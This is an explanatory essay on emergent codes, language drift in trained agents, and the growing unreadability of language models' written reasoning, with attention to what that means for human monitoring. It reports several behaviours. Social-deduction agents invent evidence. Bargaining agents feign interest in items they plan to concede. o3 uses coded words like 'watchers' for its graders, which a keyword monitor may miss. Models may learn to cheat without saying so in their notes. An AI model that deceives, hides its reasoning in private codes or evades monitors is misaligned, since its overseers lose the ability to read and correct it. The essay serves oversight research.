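With an impatient receiver but no length penalty, messages grew to about 20 symbols and stayed there. With a lazy sender but an ordinary receiver, they stayed close to 30. Shortening a message removed the informative symbols at the end, which lowered accuracy, and the penalty nearly vanished when accuracy fell. Chaabouni and colleagues' penalty was constant, which may be why it shortened messages without an impatient receiver. Even in the best of Rita and colleagues' codes, about 40% of the symbols made no difference to the answer.

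These experiments used LSTMs, a type of network older than the transformer, so the receivers' preference for long messages may not carry over to today's models. The other half of the explanation, that training does not favor shorter messages when length isn't penalized, applies to any type of network.

### Translating an invented code

An invented code would matter less if people could translate it. Ordinary machine translation learns from matched sentences in two languages, but nobody speaks both English and a code that two networks have just invented, so nobody can write the matched sentences. The belief-matching method of Andreas and colleagues does not need them.

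Suppose a car at a crossing is equally likely to be moving or waiting. Its agent sends a certain vector 90% of the time when the car is moving and 10% of the time when it is waiting, so a listener who receives the vector should be 90% sure that the car is moving. Human players say "going" 80% of the time when moving and 20% when waiting, and "stopping" the rest of the time. A listener should therefore put the chance that the car is moving at 80% after "going" and 20% after "stopping". The method measures how far a phrase's belief *q* is from the vector's belief *p* across the possible situations *x*:

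*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

For "going", *D* = 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04. For "stopping", it is about 1.15, so the translation is "going". The full method averages *D* over the situations where the message is likely to come up. Andreas and colleagues prove that a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) of a reward that ranges from 0 to 1, or about 0.27 in this example.

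When agents had to describe colours, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translations of the agents' messages than with human descriptions. Translation worked much less well in the driving game, where the listener had to tell which of two situations a message came from. The simulated human was right 57% of the time with translated messages and 77% of the time with human ones, while guessing would give 50%. Agents reading each other's vectors were right 85% of the time.

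The method can only choose among phrases that human players have already used, so it may not find an exact translation. If the agents have a word for "hexagon" and people have only "few sides" and "many sides", the closest translation is "many sides", which doesn't distinguish a hexagon from an octagon. Choosing the translation that makes the listener act correctly can even require a false statement. Suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", and it associates few sides with large shapes. To make it pull the correct lever for a large hexagon, the translation would have to be "few sides", even though a hexagon counts as having many. The method also requires knowing how likely the sender is to emit each message in each situation, which is easy to establish in a small game but much harder in open-ended work.

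### Codes invented by language models

More recent experiments start with language models, which already have words for most things. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), people and language models learned artificial languages and then communicated with them. The models learned the languages more easily but ended up with less varied ones. On average, 62% of the labels used by pairs of models were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. A small vocabulary is easier to learn but more ambiguous, and pairs with more distinct labels tended to communicate somewhat better.

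In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), models described one of ten images so that another model could pick it out. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to describe a flag in ordinary language with a single word, it made up 46% of the words it used, such as "blorple". When it could use two or three words, it made up almost none and wrote short English descriptions instead.

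Carmeli and colleagues also explicitly told the model to invent a concise language. Receivers then identified 89% of the flags from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% from ordinary English of the same length. However, the character count excludes the dictionary the sender wrote for each set of images, which had about eleven entries for ten images. A code like this would save text overall only if the agents reused the same dictionary many times. People who had not seen the dictionary could only partly understand the code. They identified 43% of flags from one invented word, compared with 85% from five words of English.

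An extremely compact code can be hard to establish. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents play a signalling game with eight objects and fixed-length messages. Eight possible messages would have been enough, one for each object, but the results at that size were fragile. In one series of runs, agents that could keep a private notebook were 40% accurate with 8 possible messages and 90% accurate with 125. Agents without a notebook did best with a moderate number of possible messages and worse with more, because they could see only their last 20 rounds and lost track of a larger code.

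In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), two models from different companies nevertheless agreed on a code with no spare messages. Each object consisted of four letters, each with eight possible values, and the sender had to describe it in 12 symbols, each with two possible values. There were therefore as many possible messages (2¹² = 4,096) as objects (8⁴ = 4,096). The models' parameters never changed. After each round, both models were told whether the receiver had picked the right object, and a separate program used the results to rewrite each model's instructions. Successful pairs encoded each letter separately as three symbols, so "z" became "ggm" and "j" became "mgm".

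In a harder version, the sender had to encode three letters, each with six possible values, in a message of eight symbols. Encoding each letter separately would take nine symbols, three per letter, so the agents had to treat the whole string as a number in base 6. They performed near chance until Anand and colleagues added several aids, including a penalty for using the same message for two objects. Even then, only some runs succeeded.

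In the successful runs, the models' instructions spell out the code in plain text, which makes it easy to audit. But this also adds computation, because the models have to process those instructions to write or read a 12-symbol message.

Anand and colleagues' codes were compact because the rules of the game fixed the length. Penalizing length can have a similar effect. Carmeli and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, in which models playing repeated games formed efficient conventions when training took account of both success and message length. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) tested a length penalty by itself, on models choosing between a longer and a shorter English construction. Without the penalty, some runs ended up always using the shorter one and others never did, depending on the random starting point. With any penalty, every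 run ended up always using the shorter one. A common safeguard, which penalizes a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, made the shift more gradual but did not prevent it.

Having to pay for tokens therefore won't make a company's models brief unless the company also rewards brevity in training, limits the length of their output or tells them to be concise.

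## Why did negotiation agents stop using English, and what prevents it?

The networks that padded their messages with useless symbols started without a language. But even agents that start with fluent English can lose it if training rewards them only for results. Researchers call this *language drift*, and the best-known case comes from a 2017 negotiation experiment at Facebook.

### Learning to bargain

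In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two agents divided a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, and the whole set was worth 10 points to each. With one book, one hat and three balls, one agent might value the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the other valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. After exchanging messages, each agent separately recorded the agreed split. Both scored zero if they reached no deal or their records differed, so they had to understand each other even though they were competing for items.

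The agents first learned to imitate people from 5,808 conversations between paid workers. These agents wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then had agents bargain with each other and used reinforcement learning to improve their scores. Training made every word an agent had written more likely if the deal scored above the running average and less likely if it scored below, with the most weight on words near the end.

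When both agents learned this way, their wording diverged from English. An agent might happen to write "balls balls to me" and get two balls. Training then makes the phrase more likely, whether or not the repetition helped. The partner, which is also learning, may come to treat the phrase as a request for two balls. The phrase then works better between these two agents than it would with an unfamiliar partner, and neither agent would score higher by returning to "I want two balls".

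Lewis and colleagues prevented this in two ways. They froze the partner after the imitation stage, so the learning agent always negotiated with a model trained only to imitate humans. They also gave the learning agent one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Its *perplexity* on human messages, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. A perplexity of 5.5 is roughly equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely words.

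Training against a frozen partner kept the agent using English, but the agent also learned to exploit that partner's weaknesses. It beat the imitation agent 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. Agents trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation agent than on people. Some versions feigned interest in a worthless item so they could concede it later.

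### The story of the shutdown

In July 2017 the experiment became a news sensation. Gizmodo collected headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". Many articles quoted an exchange in which one bot wrote "I can can I I everything else" and the other replied "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times.

Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team had stopped some runs and changed the training because it wanted bots that could bargain with people. In a blog post on 14 June, a month before the alarm, Facebook had described how the bots drifted from English and how the team corrected it.

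### Was the code efficient?

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes the bots' private language as the most efficient way for them to negotiate. The published examples don't support this. Kahn translates "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", and both versions have eight words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, but the word "five" would have been shorter. The complete line about the balls has about 20 words, and unless the repetitions had some further meaning, "I don't need the balls" would have conveyed the same thing in five.

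Batra also gave a simpler explanation, which Snopes quotes: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this kind of drift in a translation game. One network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. The first network earned a reward when the second gave a high probability to the correct German. Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. As the pair trained, the German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one case the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. The second network still correctly produced a German sentence about an older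 man looking at a table.

As with the padded codes, nothing in training encouraged the network to end a message, so the messages grew so long that Lee and colleagues had to cap them at the length of the French sentence. Even with the cap, the share of distinct words in a message fell from 87% to 65%.

Drift can also remove words. Lee and colleagues' agents often left out small grammatical words such as "to", and in another game "is it a cat?" became "is cat?". But efficiency pressure requires some penalty for each word, and neither the bargaining game nor the translation game had one. Those two games show that agents may abandon English when the reward does not depend on it. That would make English easier to displace if a developer did start to penalize length.

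### Fluent sentences with private meanings

Other kinds of drift are harder to notice than garbled text. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift in a game with cartoon scenes. A speaker network described one of two pictures, and a listener network had to pick it out. Most of the speakers had first learned to write captions from human examples.

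*Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping", and went on repeating the word.

*Semantic drift* is a change in what words refer to. For example, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, one model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have mentioned a child, although no training example linked the two words.

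In *pragmatic drift*, a sentence can be fluent and true, but the listener takes a different meaning from it than a person would. One speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest the speaker and listener might have used the sentence to mean that the hat was yellow, or that the picture was darker.

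They compared how often the right picture was chosen by people and by the listener that had trained with the speaker. These are the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing gives 50%:

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Invented its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Learned captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Learned captions, then trained for reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 79% | 69% |
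| Learned to choose among captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

People understood the speaker in the last row best. It produced 20 candidate captions with a frozen model, and training changed only how it chose among them.

Private meanings can develop even when people wrote every sentence. In another test, the speaker chose among human captions of the picture. When training changed only how the speaker chose, people were right 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The drop for people is modest, but checking the captions for grammar and truth would not have revealed it.

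In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise a more extreme possibility. Language models may use internal distinctions that people have no adequate concept for, and these distinctions could spread among interacting agents while showing only partly in their readable messages. This is so far a research proposal, not an observed effect.

### The penalty for moving away from a reference model

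A common protection against drift is to keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and penalize the new model for departing from it. If *m* is a message, training maximizes

adjusted reward = task reward − β log( π(*m*) / π_ref(*m*) )

Here π(*m*) is the probability that the model in training gives the message, π_ref(*m*) is the probability that the older copy gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over messages from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers usually call this a *KL penalty*.

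Suppose the older copy calls a child "punk" with probability 0.001, and the new model does so with probability 0.5. The logarithm is log(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 6.2, so with β = 0.1 each use of the word lowers the reward by 0.62. The agents will keep using "punk" only if it otherwise raises their reward by more than that.

Suppose the older copy would describe a certain picture as "Mike has a hat" 20% of the time, while a speaker that has given the sentence a private meaning might use it 40% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is log 2 ≈ 0.7, and the penalty is only 0.07. The formula depends on how likely the words are and not on what the listener does with them, so it gives little protection against pragmatic drift.

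Lazaridou and colleagues' results fit this. The penalty raised the average log-probability of the speaker's messages under an ordinary language model from −442, which indicates gibberish, to about −12, close to the original captioner's −9. But people still understood the penalized speaker less well than the original captioner, choosing correctly 69% of the time compared with 78%.

A penalty that is too strong also discourages new wording that would help with the task, so developers have to tune β for each kind of training.

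### Tying words to their meanings

Rewarding fluency has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that a fluent sentence such as "democracy is a political system" could serve as a code for two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a second reward, called *visual grounding*, based on the photograph that came with each caption. A separate network, trained to match captions with photographs, scored how well the English message fitted the picture.

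| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English–German network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, plus a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, plus rewards for fluency and fit to the photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

These fluency rewards came from a model trained on Wikipedia articles. With a model trained on picture captions, the English score reached 26.2, almost its starting level. Lee and colleagues saw no cases like "punk" when they used both rewards.

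The rewards for English also improved the German by more than three points, so the drifted code was worse for the task than something close to English. The rewards probably helped by keeping the agents from searching through a vast number of poor codes. But the method needs a picture for each message, and nothing obvious could replace the picture in a discussion of contract law or a software bug.

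Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used no pictures. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher on the task for a short time, together with a partner.
3. Have the teacher write messages, and train the student to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Let the student's partner adapt to the student's messages, and start again.

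The limit in step 3 matters because, in a short period of imitation, the student learns regular patterns more easily than odd ones. A separate language model usually rated the student's English after imitation as more natural than the teacher's.

In the same translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Capping the message length reduced the English loss to 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing in imitation of human text, as Facebook had done. The English still drifted when they used a little imitation, and using enough to stop the drift left the German scores 0.9 to 3.6 points below those of seeded iterated learning.

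The protection lasted only while the method was running. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English deteriorated rapidly. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), identified a weakness in each method. Mixed-in imitation could collapse late in training, and seeded iterated learning produced models that predicted human text less well. It combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

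### Language models that learn together

All these experiments used small networks with limited knowledge of English. Models with much more pretraining can also drift from English, though they might be expected to retain it better. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates do chores while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, everyone discusses who did it and votes to eject someone.

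Winning the game is weak evidence that any particular message was useful, so Sarkar and colleagues also rewarded each message by its effect on the listeners. The reward was the change in the total probability that the living crewmates gave to the true imposter. If three crewmates each raised their probability from 25% to 50%, the speaker received 0.75. The full method, which also trained crewmates to identify the imposter from the discussion, won twice as often as ordinary reinforcement learning.

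The models kept to English only with careful training. When the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped using natural language within a few rounds. They wrote random tokens instead and stopped improving, so this drift did not help them win.

A different failure sometimes occurred when all the crewmates learned together. They stopped speaking and sent blank lines, which came to mean "I am a crewmate". Only the imposter still talked, and the crewmates voted out whoever spoke. Although a blank line is the shortest possible message, the crewmates were rewarded for exposing the imposter, not for using fewer words. They won almost every game until the imposter could adapt. Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one crewmate, much as Facebook had frozen the negotiating partner.

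Some drift came from training other skills. To move or vote, the agents had to produce special action tokens, and reinforcement learning made these tokens more likely everywhere, including in conversation. Training the model to predict what it would observe next largely kept the tokens out of conversation. The final agents wrote readable English, often naming a suspect and giving evidence, but they sometimes made the evidence up, so a person monitoring the discussion could understand every message and still be misled.

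More recent work often trains language models under conditions that give them less reason to build a shared code. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a modern counterpart to the Facebook experiment, reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent, rewarded for the money it gained, progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. The agent also did well against models it had not met in training. A code that only its training partners understood would not have worked on those models.

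Competition can also keep agents using English. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models through games such as Don't Say It, in which each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. Because one player's win is the other's loss, they cannot both benefit from a private convention. Cooperative training is more likely to cause drift from English because teammates can share the benefits of such a convention.

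*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) removes the KL penalty by setting β to zero, because the penalty can restrict exploration. Another language model scores the agents' agreement, and they receive no reward if they fail to agree. The final agreement must therefore make sense to an outside reader, though the reward does not directly depend on the messages that led to it.

A more dependable approach is to keep the reward from shaping the wording. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), an ordinary program calculates every offer, and the language model only puts it into words. The design builds on work by He and colleagues, who found that separating strategy from wording avoided degenerate language and led to more agreements. However, the agent cannot learn more persuasive wording from its results.

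This drift cannot happen through training once a model's parameters stop changing. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to call for a secret language, and some reports treated this as a conspiracy. Kahn notes that the agents were models that had finished training and no longer learned from their actions, and suggests that they were imitating science fiction and human posts. Such models can still agree on a code within a conversation, as in the signalling games, but doing so does not change their parameters.

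Kahn thinks private codes are quite likely if future agents learn continuously while cooperating with similar agents. Every partner in such a system would be learning, so developers would have to deliberately freeze some agents to get the protection that worked for Facebook and for Sarkar and colleagues.

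## Does training language models for reward and brevity make their written reasoning unreadable?

A model that writes notes before it answers is much like two agents that learn together. It reads its own notes, so when training changes how it uses a word, its writing and reading can change together. Unless developers add another constraint, only habits from pretraining keep the word close to its ordinary meaning, since the model has no partner whose weights are fixed. In several recent models, those habits have partly weakened.

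### What a reward for the answer leaves open

Suppose training gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *x* is the problem, *y* the correct answer and *z* the notes, then

expected reward = Σ π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sum covers every set of notes the model might write. The first factor is the probability that the model writes those notes, and the second is the probability that it then answers correctly. The formula does not reward readable notes, so a model that writes "violet" for 391 scores just as well if it still answers correctly.

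Sullivan and Koller (2026) used this formula in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* to compare reinforcement learning with training by imitation. They defined drift as the statistical distance between a model's text and human text. A model that imitates a fixed set of examples can drift only so far while it keeps getting better at predicting them, but they proved that drift has no upper limit when only the answer is rewarded.

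The proof shows only that drift can happen. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to what a model already does, so Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly on tasks that require new behaviour. They trained three small models on school arithmetic, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of imitation for each. Other models then read part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed the trained model's answer.

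Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, and its notes were as easy to follow after reinforcement learning as after imitation. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B started below 10%, and their notes were harder to follow after reinforcement learning, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. For both of these models, copies from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble reading each other's notes than copies from separate imitation runs did, so a copy trained on the same problems may not be a good monitor. The drift was mild, though. One Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which a reader could easily take for an ordinary mistake.

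Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they infer that keeping notes readable will reduce performance. This inference is weaker than it sounds because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the notes. If people get a problem wrong 5% of the time, a model that writes perfect English and never makes a mistake is infinitely far from human text by this measure. Sullivan and Koller respond that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that follows human-style notes with correct answers must be reading those notes in a new way. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English that few people would have thought of. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

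### What a charge for length adds

Developers often want shorter notes, because tokens cost money. The simplest way to get them is to change the reward to

reward = *c* − λ*n*

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of tokens in the notes, and λ is the charge per token. If λ is 0.0001, notes of 1,200 tokens cost 0.12 and notes of 700 tokens cost 0.07. The shorter notes then earn more on average unless they lower accuracy by more than five percentage points.

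A penalty on each token favours short reasoning, but it gives a model no reason to prefer a code word to an English word that also takes one token. The model can first shorten its reasoning a lot by dropping repeated checks and phrases like "let me think about this again", which makes the reasoning easier to read. It can then drop grammatical words, which a person can usually put back. Readers lose more when the model leaves out whole steps.

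DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, used a length penalty to train DeepSeek V3.2. The blog post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* looks at the model's notes on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The notes start in nearly complete sentences, but as they go on, the model drops verbs, leaves out the spaces after commas and shortens the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

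Each of these abbreviations takes two tokens, while the full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The post concludes that the model is imitating hurried human notes from its training data. It also cites a Chinese phrase in a model's notes where one character was replaced by another that sounds the same. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, and a model, which doesn't type, probably learned it from their writing.

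Only the shortened words were restored for the token count, so dropping verbs may still have saved tokens. But the model kept shortening words under the length penalty even though this used more tokens than plain English, which suggests that the penalty controls length only roughly. The post adds that a good essayist's English is far denser than most model notes, so a model could become much briefer before English limited it.

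Jargon in the text that users see can be just as wasteful. Sullivan and Koller quote a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land". An online translator shortens it to "Only owners can merge".

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. The model did well on mathematics and programming, but its written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, particularly English and Chinese.

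*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes two changes DeepSeek made to its training to make R1's reasoning more readable than that of its predecessor, R1-Zero. The company first trained a model to imitate written reasoning, including R1-Zero samples that people had filtered and corrected. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.

DeepSeek tested that reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's notes became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

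Language mixing makes text only modestly less readable, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence and a reader who knows both can follow. It may also happen because the model is better at some languages than others. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that as reinforcement learning continues, a model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its pretraining, and performance in less common languages gets much worse.

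Some later models also mix languages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These figures appear in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which a commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

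### Odd words in OpenAI's models

The strangest written reasoning that outsiders have seen comes from OpenAI's models. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that the notes of o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, were full of words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" where they made little sense. They found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text. GPT-5's notes had similar oddities. Sullivan and Koller reproduce some from a programming task, including the complete sentence "Ear illusions."

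This vocabulary grew during the part of training that teaches a model to solve problems. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen reported that it grew even faster on difficult science questions than on safety tests. It was therefore not just a reaction to being tested for bad behaviour. The words also changed meaning with the context and never developed stable definitions.

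A few of the odd words have a recognisable use. "Craft", for example, often marks the point where the model moves from its private notes to the answer, as in "let's craft message to final". But according to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about the interview, Schoen estimates that the odd words are close to their English meaning only about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret.

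Unusual uses of ordinary words can be harder to notice. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) follows o3 through the same stage of training, before any safety training. The model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work, and a term's meaning could change during training. It also used "Redwood", the name of a safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing.

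"Illusions" stands out because it is far too frequent and often makes no sense. "Watchers" fits its sentences well enough that Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice that it had taken on a special meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues saw the same semantic drift when a speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. A reader who knows the new meaning can still follow the notes, but a monitor that searches for words like "grader" may miss it.

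### Does the unreadable text do any work?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and used an AI judge to grade how readable their written reasoning was. All the models except Claude produced stretches of apparently meaningless text, then gave perfectly readable answers. Their reasoning was less readable on harder questions. On Jose's scale, where higher scores mean less readable text, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output about 3.3.

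Jose then made models answer from only the readable parts of their notes, and accuracy fell by 53%, so the models had evidently been relying on the unreadable parts too. But when Jose sampled several sets of notes for the same question, the less readable sets were no more likely to lead to the right answer.

These two results are compatible. A model that has written an intermediate result in private shorthand needs that shorthand to finish, even if it could have solved the problem equally well in English. Deleting text also removes forward passes, which the model may have been using regardless of what the text meant. Replacing the unreadable parts with the same amount of neutral filler would help separate the effect of the words from that of the extra computation.

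Some people who have read a lot of models' written reasoning doubt the scores. In the discussion under *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, one participant said they had looked at hundreds of samples from DeepSeek, MiniMax and other developers without naturally getting nonsense. Another found R1's reasoning usually quite legible. R1-Zero and R1 also scored nearly the same, even though DeepSeek had changed its training to make R1 more readable. Either those changes achieved little or the AI judge was measuring something other than readability.

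Researchers have proposed several explanations for text like this, and each predicts something different.

If the odd text is *useful compression*, each token contributes more to the reasoning than a token of English could. Removing the text should then lower accuracy, and translating it into English should make it longer. Clipped grammar fits this explanation fairly well. Repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim" don't, because repeating a word doesn't save tokens. In one transcript quoted in the discussion, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row.

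*Harmless residue* would come from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A model that happened to write "illusions" before a correct answer could have kept the word, much as the Facebook bots may have kept their repetitions. Removing residue should leave accuracy unchanged, and the residue should have no stable meaning. Schoen's estimate that most uses are too vague to interpret fits this well. A word might also start as residue and later acquire a use, so that it has meaning in only some sentences.

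A *training artefact* would come from a particular step in a developer's training process, so it should vary between developers and disappear when the training changes, without any loss of ability. A researcher who studied o3 says in the discussion that its long repetitions seem to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the model had learned to solve problems. Notes from before safety training had far fewer repetitions, but their words had already shifted in meaning. Another participant suggests that OpenAI trained later models on o3's notes and that those models inherited its style.

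Differences between developers suggest that at least the strangest text is an artefact rather than an efficient way to reason. Several participants have seen nothing as odd as o3's notes from any other company, even in more capable models. If nonsense words made reasoning more efficient, other companies' models should have developed them too. But the comparison isn't clean, because a company may have trained its models to write readable notes without announcing it. Anthropic, for example, trained some Claude models with rewards that depended partly on their notes, and later Claude models learned from the notes of earlier ones. We therefore can't infer from Claude's readable English what happens when a company rewards only the answer.

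Training for brevity probably explains the missing verbs and skipped steps. The shifting vocabulary looks more like the drift in Lee and colleagues' translation game, where the reward did not depend on the words.

### Which rewards damage the notes

A developer can predict some of the damage before training begins. A reward based on the notes tends to do harm when the highest-scoring notes cannot also describe the reasoning needed for the answer. A reward for writing in capital letters is harmless, because a model can describe any calculation in capitals. A reward for sound intermediate steps can make the notes more informative. But if training rewards cheating on a task and penalizes mentioning it in the notes, a model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

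Whether a length penalty does harm depends on how strict it is. Thirty tokens are enough to write out all three steps of the pencil problem, so a model with that limit can still show its work. With a limit of five tokens, it would have to do most of the calculation internally or invent abbreviations. In experiments where a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips, a strict length penalty produced abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what the model was tracking. The notes stayed readable when the rewards left room for an honest description. Rewards that conflicted with honest description were also harder to train on, because models have a strong tendency to describe their reasoning openly.

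*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) also lists compression as one way that models' notes became harder to monitor, though further training improved the notes.

This conflict is more likely on hard tasks, which may need more steps than the length limit allows. Models that are better at doing arithmetic without writing it out also lose less by skipping steps. A fixed penalty per token can therefore make written reasoning less readable as models become more capable.

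### Notes that only strong readers can follow

Short notes that a capable model can follow can be useless to a weaker one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured this with about 84,000 sets of notes from 12 open models. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each set and recorded how often those models could finish the problem.

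More accurate models tended to write less useful notes, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but its notes ranked eleventh of the twelve for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were large exceptions. They were also among the four most accurate models, at about 70%, but their notes ranked first and third. Both wrote at length, with a good deal of repetition. The correlation was still −0.37 after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

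The strongest commercial models are harder to study because their developers hide the raw notes. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, compared reasoning text from four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This text may not match the models' raw notes, though similar text from two open models resembled those models' raw notes in wording and structure. Luo and colleagues divided each solution into passages, then counted the passages and the successive steps they covered. The table gives the medians for competition mathematics.

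| Model | Accuracy | Passages | Successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.8% | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 60 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 96 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | 136 | 13 |

Astra covered about as many successive steps as the others but explored far fewer side branches, which made its reasoning shorter without hiding anything. It also left out small steps. To check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, Opus split the multiplication into parts and added them up. Astra wrote "verify420261 /1014161 yes", running 101 and 4161 together without an equals sign. A person can decode this only by redoing the calculation.

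Luo and colleagues then gave the text, without its final answer, to other models. All of them could use the reasoning from Sol and Opus with little loss of accuracy. With Astra's reasoning, the strong models did nearly as well as Astra, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano did much worse. Sometimes the reasoning contained the correct result and the weaker model still gave a different answer. These models did much better with Astra's reasoning than without any, so it was still partly readable to them. Luo and colleagues did not show that brevity caused the difference, since the texts also differed in style and content. They suggest testing this by writing out the missing steps and checking whether the weaker models' accuracy recovers.

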